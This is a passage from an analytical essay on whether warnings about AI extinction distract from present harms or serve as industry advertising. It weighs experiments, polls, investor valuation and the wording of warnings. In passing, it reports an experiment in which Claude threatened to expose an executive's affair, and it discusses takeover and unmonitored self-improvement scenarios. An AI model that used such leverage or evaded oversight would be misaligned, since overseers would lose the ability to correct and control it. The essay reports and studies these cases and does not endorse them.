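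They also doubted the further premise, because the total amount of attention is not always fixed and rules for current systems may reduce future risks too. But they acknowledged some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might make a system fairer without making it easier to control. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

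Their analysis is a good answer to anyone who asserts all four effects, but Lennard's argument requires much less. It works if executives can change the subject by talking about extinction, even if investment and legislation stay the same. Experiments can test whether audiences do change the subject.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New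 York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some will look significant by luck, so they adjusted their p-values upwards. (A p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines really had none.)

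| Rating | Study and scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
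| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the rating of their impact in Study 2 fell, and the larger Study 3 did not replicate that fall. The Study 3 result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

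But ratings are a poor measure of competition for attention, because a person can rate two dangers as equally serious and still have time to write to a politician about only one. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas the public has been hearing these warnings for years. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concluded from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously, in a University of Zurich statement, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

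Extinction warnings might also be too weak to distract many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They report that concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote this ten months before Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which reached far more people than earlier warnings, but people who read a post do not necessarily join a campaign.

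### Legislatures, newsrooms and funders

Myers West was worried about regulators, and surveys of the public provide little evidence about them. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe a common view among AI ethics scholars that people worried about extinction are better organised, recruit more students and place more allies in influential jobs. On this view, regulators, academics and funders have followed them and neglected present harms. Safety advocates sometimes deny this imbalance. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will regard any money spent on it as wasted.

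The critics' best example is Britain, where the government closed its AI ethics board just as ministers took up the extinction warning. The timing alone doesn't show that one decision caused the other. But the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords listed cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation as more immediate dangers, though they did not rule out a catastrophe.

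American politicians also kept working on present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debate weighs risks, notes that the White House was discussing existential risk from AI in 2023. Yet President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical framings of AI, but not extinction, as especially prominent in American policy debates.

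The evidence on money and news coverage is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues note that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding and that public interest in their subject, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew. But that funding might have been larger without the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi note that alarmist news coverage of AI often covers existential themes, which shows that those themes are popular with editors but not that they replaced other coverage. A better test would be to check whether stories about wrongful arrests or data centres became rarer in the weeks when extinction dominated the news.

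Distraction may also hurt people in poorer countries, and neither surveys of Americans and Britons nor a count of California's laws can detect that. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' fear of extinction can mean "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones, and mentions misinformation in Kenya that predates language models.

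### Do warnings make AI seem more capable?

Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. It is unclear how far this supports the critics, because the question asked whether AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, which mixes how powerful AI is with how likely the harm is. In Study 2, Hoes and Gilardi also asked how powerful people thought AI was, which is much closer to the critics' claim, but the main article does not report the answers.

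Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They surveyed 815 Americans with no background in computer science before and after they read about AI. Of these, 97 read a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

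After the reading, these readers' opinion of AI's effect on society was 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their faith in safety testing was 0.32 points lower. Overall, they did not become more convinced that AI would match or replace human workers. Among those with an opinion, the share who expected AI to manage medical treatment at least as well as doctors within 10 to 20 years fell from 35% to 31%, a change too small to interpret. Across all six questions about replacing people, the data were seven times as likely if the reading had no effect as if it had a meaningful one.

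The share who thought AI would put human experts out of work did rise, as the critics would expect, by about nine percentage points. By the researchers' standard this was only weak evidence, and one such result among thirteen measures could easily be due to chance. The Doomsday group also had no control group. But hundreds of other participants answered the same questions after reading neutral explainers, and their opinions of AI's social effect and of safety testing rose slightly, so the questions probably didn't cause the fall in the Doomsday group.

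Hou and colleagues used the explainers to test a complaint like Emily Bender's about everyday language for AI. Half of the participants who read them saw versions in which AI systems think, understand and decide, and the rest saw versions that described AI systems as tools people use. The wording made little difference to their opinions. The researchers acknowledge that years of exposure to such language might have an effect that a single session doesn't.

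Longer events can move people much further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a book talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject moved most. Anyone who answers 70% must believe that future AI will be extremely powerful, so the event strengthened that belief. But these people had chosen to attend and were already very worried. They were also judging a future system, which a person can fear without thinking any better of the chatbots now on sale.

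Telling people that AI will arrive soon seems to do less. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) describes an experiment that political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults. Some participants read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group did not. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely changed when they expected job losses to happen or how much they supported help such as retraining.

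If warnings work as advertising, they should also make people more favorable towards AI. But in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment within a nationally representative survey, people who read about AI as a Pandora's box supported it less than people who read about it as social progress. Menacing pictures made no difference. *Safety Nudges* (2026) studied warnings about everyday risks that appeared while people used chatbots. Users afterwards rated the answers as correct less often, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. Those warnings were not about extinction, but the results suggest that people can become warier of a product without giving it up.

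A direct test of the critics' claim would randomly assign people to read a warning of extinction, an equally impressive account of AI without the danger, or something unrelated. Some of the warnings should come from an AI company and others from a university. The test would then ask people what AI can do now and offer them a real choice, such as whether to spend part of their payment on a chatbot subscription. The questions should cover tasks for which researchers know the answer, because a warning that raises someone's opinion of AI might be correcting an underestimate. Managers and investors should take part as well as ordinary consumers, since Michael Serazio's theory depends on people who decide what to buy for others.

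### Public opinion in 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), taken after Coxon's resignation, reported at the end of September that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed such standards.

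It is less clear that the warnings made people more hostile. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. The poll's margin of error was three points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference between the two polls is about four points, so the rise could be chance. Even if the rise was real, it could have had several causes other than the warnings, including the Hugging Face break-in and the local disputes over data centres.

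The polls give little support to the idea that warnings leave the public eager for AI. In the Reuters poll, only 11% thought its effect on society was positive, and 55% thought slower development would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported in October on an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted to keep AI under human control. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances.

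Concern about extinction had not replaced other worries either. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Polls by CBS News and AP-NORC both found concern about jobs, and in the AP-NORC poll members of both parties shared it.

None of these polls measured whether people had become more impressed by what AI can do, and occasional polls can't easily isolate the effect of one month's news. A continuous survey might be able to isolate it. The sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones (2024) built an automated system that surveys Americans every day about whether they support further AI development. By the end of May 2026, it had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people, or only about eleven people a day. At that rate, confirming a three-point change would take roughly six months of answers on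 each side of an event.

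## Does the objection apply equally to risk claims and timeline claims?

Jacob Coxon's resignation post combined a risk claim with a short timeline. Critics who say such warnings help the industry seldom specify which of the two claims helps it. Investors have obvious reasons to welcome news that AGI is near and to dislike news that it is dangerous.

### Four positions that people hold

Risk claims are about what would happen if somebody built advanced AI, and timeline claims are about when somebody will build it, so neither follows from the other. People hold all four combinations of short or long timelines and high or low risk. A person can think, for example, that superintelligence is a century away and will kill everyone when it comes, or that it will arrive next year and cure cancer.

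| Position | Who holds it | Timing | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and dangerous | AI Futures Project | AI better than the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 | Companies are not on track to align it |
| Dangerous, with no date | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Nobody knows | Lethal |
| Near and mostly beneficial | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | Superintelligence within a few years | Serious challenges, but greater prosperity, health and freedom |
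| Neither | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition | People can keep AI under control |

The AI Futures Project's claims about risk and about timelines are logically separate, but its forecasters think AGI is more dangerous if it arrives soon. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. They argued that companies would then be using a misaligned system to build its successors, and that China could probably steal the method for training it.

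Soares and Yudkowsky decline to give a date in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. They call such predictions "hard calls" and don't claim to be able to make them.

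The book Soares co-wrote leaves open when superintelligence will arrive, but he has been more specific elsewhere. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Like Evan Hubinger's estimate, that is partly a timeline claim. If nothing short of superintelligence could kill everyone, Soares must also think superintelligence is more likely than not to arrive within ten years.

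Critics of doom talk discuss Zuckerberg's position the least. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that people would be using superintelligence "in the next few years" to make discoveries and start businesses, and he predicted that it would increase employment over time. He also wrote that he didn't understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* dates the essay to August 10, 2026, a month before Coxon resigned.

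Narayanan qualified his position in a September 2026 note about how much research Anthropic delegates to AI. He wrote that nobody was close to superintelligence, but he thought that "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop that runs without people, could upset the balance that keeps people in control. That is a risk claim without a date, though much milder than Soares and Yudkowsky's.

### What an investor pays for

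Investors want their money back within a certain period, often about ten years for a venture fund. If AGI will be profitable, news that it will arrive within that period makes a stake in an AI company worth more. Leopold Aschenbrenner's backers, for instance, invested because he forecast that AGI was close. But news that AGI is dangerous threatens the profit, because accidents lead to lawsuits and frightened governments pass laws.

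An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a stake in an AI company is worth

value = p × M × (1 − d)

where p is the chance that AGI arrives within the life of the investment, M is the payoff if it does, and d is the chance that an accident, legal liability or regulation wipes out the payoff. Let M be 100.

| What the investor comes to believe | p | d | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
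| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| AGI is nearer | 0.30 | 0.05 | 28.5 |
| AGI is more dangerous | 0.10 | 0.30 | 7 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 | 21 |

The danger alone cuts the value by about a quarter, but the joint warning more than doubles it. With p at 0.30, the joint warning lowers the value only if d exceeds about 0.68, because 0.30 × 100 × (1 − d) is then below 9.5.

This example supports the critics' objection because the investor starts out doubtful. An investor who already gave AGI a 30% chance would learn nothing from the short timeline, so the same warning would reduce the value from 28.5 to 21. A young company with sceptical investors may therefore gain from a frightening forecast that would hurt an established one. Sam Altman's tone became more reassuring as OpenAI grew, which is consistent with this, though he may have had other reasons.

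The example also suggests that a purely commercial speaker should sound like Zuckerberg, because "near and safe" is worth 28.5 to the investor and "near and dangerous" is worth only 21. Anyone who claims that executives warn of danger to raise money has to explain how the warning helps them do so beyond what the short timeline already does.

### Why investors can ignore extinction

Extinction would be the most complete loss possible, but it doesn't belong in d, because it would leave nobody to collect on any investment and so an investor can't avoid it by buying something else. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), written two days after Coxon resigned, reports that Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when the reporter asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse.

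The investors Axios interviewed had more ordinary fears. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried about operational and security failures. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. Paul Kedrosky, another investor, said some people feared that talk of doom would prompt the White House to take a share of Anthropic, which would dilute everyone else's. So d depends mostly on regulation, liability and accidents that people survive.

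Extinction risk lowers the value of an AI stake even for an investor who cares only about futures with survivors. Suppose there is a 30% chance of AGI and a 20% chance that AGI, once built, kills everyone. Out of 100 futures, 70 have no AGI, 24 have AGI and survivors, and 6 have no survivors. AGI arrives in 24 of the 94 futures the investor cares about, or about 25.5%, compared with 30% if there were no extinction risk. The stake therefore loses about 15% of its value, because extinction happens only in futures where AI shares would otherwise have paid off.

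*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model, in which a higher risk of extinction reduces the premium investors pay for AI shares. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and preface, and AI agents generated the rest. He warns that another proposition in the paper is incorrect as written, but that error does not affect this result.

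Investors' indifference is poor evidence that the danger is small. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh argued that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on reducing extinction risk. Much of the benefit would go to future generations and people in other countries, who don't pay for it. An investor could agree with Soares about the danger and still leave it out of a valuation.

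### When danger is good for business

So far the example has kept the payoff M fixed, but some dangers could increase it. Axios explained that if AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence also thought the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the meetings where a company presents itself to investors before listing its shares.

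In the example, suppose defensive spending raises M from 100 to 120 and fear of regulation raises d from 0.05 to 0.20. The value rises slightly, from 9.5 to 9.6, though the investor's view of when AGI will arrive hasn't changed. This is an exception to the rule that only claims that AGI is near raise the value. But customers pay for defences against threats they expect to face soon, such as AI that helps hackers. They would have little reason to buy protection this year against a superintelligence that might arrive in 2080.

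Chen's model contains another exception. In it, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, leaving them a quarter worse off. AI shares gain when this happens, so households buy them as insurance. If the chance of such an advance is 1% in each period, the price of AI shares relative to their dividends is roughly twice that of other shares. A prediction that AI will take people's income can therefore raise share prices, even though a prediction that AI will kill people lowers them.

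The model shows what could happen, but the evidence that it does happen is only anecdotal. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) reports that a speculative essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah, about the damage AI might do to the economy and markets, got investors' attention in February. Seven months later, many of them showed little concern about extinction. But the economic scenario could also give them a reason to sell, since people who lose their jobs buy less.

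Gary Marcus goes further and blames talk of extinction itself. He wrote that whenever people scream that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more", and he thinks a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. His examples of successful doomer publicity include Soares and Yudkowsky's book, which gives no date, and Coxon's thread, which does. He gives no investment figures to show that either brought in money, so we can't tell from his examples whether investors responded to the warning of danger, to the claim that it is near, or to neither.

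### The capability claim inside a risk claim

Critics can also deny that the two claims are so separate. Serazio asks what could be more powerful than "an extinction-level technology". To end humanity, a system would have to defeat people who were trying to stop it, so anyone who says AI could do this is also saying AI can become extremely capable. Richard Seymour makes a similar complaint about the word "goal".

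Safety advocates can reply that a conditional claim does not imply that today's AI is powerful. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" could be true even if no useful chatbot existed. Szilard's warning likewise did not imply that the uranium then on sale could destroy a city. Serazio reasons from AI that could end civilisation to AI that can answer work emails, which requires the further premise that the AI on sale today is the same as, or similar to, the AI in the warning. A timeline claim comes much closer to supplying that premise, because a system due next year would probably resemble this year's.

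The reply is logically correct, but the warning still depends partly on a claim about capability. Nobody worries about what would happen if someone built a perpetual motion machine, because nobody can build one. A risk claim is worth making only if the dangerous system is possible. The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that most people are less frightened than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe anyone can or will build superintelligence, and that few of them are firmly convinced building it would go well.

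An advocate who wants to alarm those people has to convince them that superintelligence is feasible, and the most persuasive evidence is what AI can already do. Soares and Yudkowsky use such evidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post for the book's first anniversary. The post describes agents that automate hours of programming, credits Anthropic's Mythos with "nation-state-level hacking ability", and repeats Dwarkesh Patel's account of secret AI "civilizations" at OpenAI. It presents all this as evidence of danger, but a salesman could use much of it unchanged to promote AI.

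A risk claim therefore need not include anything about today's products, though a persuasive one usually does. How much such claims help the companies depends on what listeners infer from them. In Hou and colleagues' study, for instance, people who read the doomsday material did not become more convinced overall that AI could do people's jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to treat risk claims and timeline claims separately. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that their economic argument, which is about barriers to adoption, is largely different from their safety argument, which is that people can control AI without first solving alignment. They think a person can coherently accept one and reject the other.

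Someone who accepted only the economic argument might expect AI to become dangerous in a laboratory decades before it transformed the economy. A warning from that person would be bad advertising, because investors would expect liability and regulation without early profits. Someone who accepted only the safety argument could share Zuckerberg's hope for rapid and mostly beneficial change.

The separation has limits, because both arguments start from the premise that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn, in the same essay, that anyone who mixes their worldview with that of *AI 2027* may get an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Someone who doubts the economic forecasts because they think superintelligence is impossible can't consistently fear it. But if they expect slow adoption because hospitals and courts change slowly, they can still fear what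 a capable system might do before those institutions catch up.

### What the warnings ask for

The charge that warnings bring favourable rules applies more to risk claims than to timeline claims. Legislators have no reason to require a licence for a harmless technology, even if they hear it will arrive next year. David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic is therefore mainly about risk claims, although a short timeline may persuade legislators to hurry. Whether the resulting rules would help or hurt the industry depends on what the people issuing the warnings ask for.

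Some people who warn of the risk want a halt. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* describes a statement that called for restrictions on developing superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had signed it, but by October 2025 no leader of an AI company had. Several company leaders had signed the 2023 extinction statement, which also made a risk claim without a date but did not ask for restrictions on development.

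In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the AI Futures Project's proposal to postpone superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open about it, and spreading power among more companies and countries. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments imposed this delay, it would hurt the investors whom a short timeline attracts, because a venture fund that has to repay its investors by 2036 would gain nothing from AGI in 2040.

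But investors also consider whether governments will agree to a halt. In the invented example, let q be the chance that a halt succeeds and wipes out the payoff. If the forecast raises p to 0.30 and the other dangers stay at 5%, the stake is worth 28.5 × (1 − q), which is less than the original 9.5 only if q is more than two-thirds. An investor who believes the forecast and thinks a halt is unlikely will still want to buy. Asking for a halt is good evidence that the forecasters aren't trying to sell AI, but their forecast can still help people who are.

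Demands for regulation and a slower pace harm the companies less. In their joint statement of November 2025, Kapoor and colleagues favoured transparency from developers, independent audits and measures to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about both the danger and the date, but both teams could support these measures. A government therefore doesn't have to settle either question before it acts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also reported a statement in which about 1,337 industry employees asked the United States to help them pace AI progress.

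A third kind of warning supports a request for money to build AI more carefully than a rival would, as OpenAI's founders proposed in 2015. This pitch needs both the timeline claim and the risk claim, because there is no hurry to fund the careful company if AGI is far away and no reason to prefer it if AGI is safe. Fear of AGI also brings money directly to the speaker. Marcus finds it terrifying that people in these companies have justified to themselves working on a technology they consider dangerous. The criti-hype objection is much stronger against this pitch than against a campaign for a ban, even if the speakers make identical predictions.

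### How to word a warning

Someone who wants governments to take precautions without attracting investors could warn about dangerous AGI without predicting when it will arrive. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that people must be able to act "from a position of uncertainty", since nobody may know the date until it is too late. They mention that expert forecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI won gold that July. But a politician can always postpone dealing with a danger that has no date.

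A warning can usefully compromise on timelines by giving a probability. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. They agreed that society needs a sensible plan in either case. The difference between 20% and 50% could more than double the value of an investor's stake, but a government deciding whether to prepare doesn't need that precision, so a warning could give the lower figure and be almost as persuasive.

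Headlines often omit the probability. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, gave a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government. Patel (2026) put "We could be 12 months away" in the title of *Paul Christiano*. The title of *AI 2027* had a similar problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since published *AI 2040*, in which the year is a target for delay, not a forecast. Readers who see only the titles may conclude that the group has moved its prediction thirteen years later.

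Narayanan's note suggests tying a warning to an event instead of a year. He considers closed-loop self-improvement a more important and tractable target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. He also distinguishes steps that people often confuse: delegating tasks to AI, automating them, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. A warning about closed-loop self-improvement would be as relevant in 2047 as in 2027, and it wouldn't imply that today's chatbots are capable of it.

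Christiano also said he wanted companies to pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Someone combining these approaches might warn that nobody yet knows how to control AI far more capable than people, and add that today's products are not that capable. They might estimate about a one-in-five chance that somebody builds such an AI before 2029, and ask governments to forbid companies from letting AI develop its successors without human oversight. An investor could still treat the one-in-five chance as a reason to buy shares, but a company would find it hard to use the rest of the warning as an advertisement.
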